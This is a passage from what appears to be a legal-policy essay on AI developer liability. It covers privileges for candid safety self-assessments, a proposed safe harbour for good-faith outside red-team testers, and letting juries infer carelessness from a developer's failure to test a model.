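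Another proposal is to protect candid self-assessments from disclosure. Courts have been reluctant to do this on their own. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have many other reasons to carry them out. Congress has created a narrow protection for lenders, which can keep the results of certain voluntary discrimination tests privileged if they take appropriate corrective action on any likely violation. A lender loses the protection if it publishes the results or uses them in its defence.

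A similar rule for AI developers would reward those that fix the problems they find. But an injured person could lose the best evidence of what the developer knew, and the parties would argue about whether a new filter adequately fixed the problem. The protection would be easier to justify if it covered only the developer's analysis and left test results, incident logs and release decisions open to discovery.

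Outside testers could look for dangers that a company would prefer not to find. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. The promise would need conditions, because attackers might pose as researchers. The promise also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which involved at least one model that the public could not use. Outside evaluations of autonomous agents can go wrong too, so such a safe harbour should not excuse testers who harm others.

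Courts or legislatures could instead let a jury infer from a failure to test that the developer was careless, or even that a danger existed. Under California's employment rules, a lack of bias testing is already relevant evidence. In the example above, if the inference raised victims' chance of winning a suit over an untested model from 40% to 80%, releasing the model without a test would cost $80 million instead of $40 million. Testing and fixing would then be worthwhile as long as the fix cost less than $750 million.

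The objection to holding a missing evaluation against a developer is that a proper one might have found nothing, and a developer cannot test for every danger that someone later thinks of. Inferring carelessness is fairest when the danger was known, a suitable test existed and the developer had no good reason to skip it. To infer that the test would have revealed the danger, a jury should need further evidence, such as an expert's finding that the version of the model that caused the harm fails the test.
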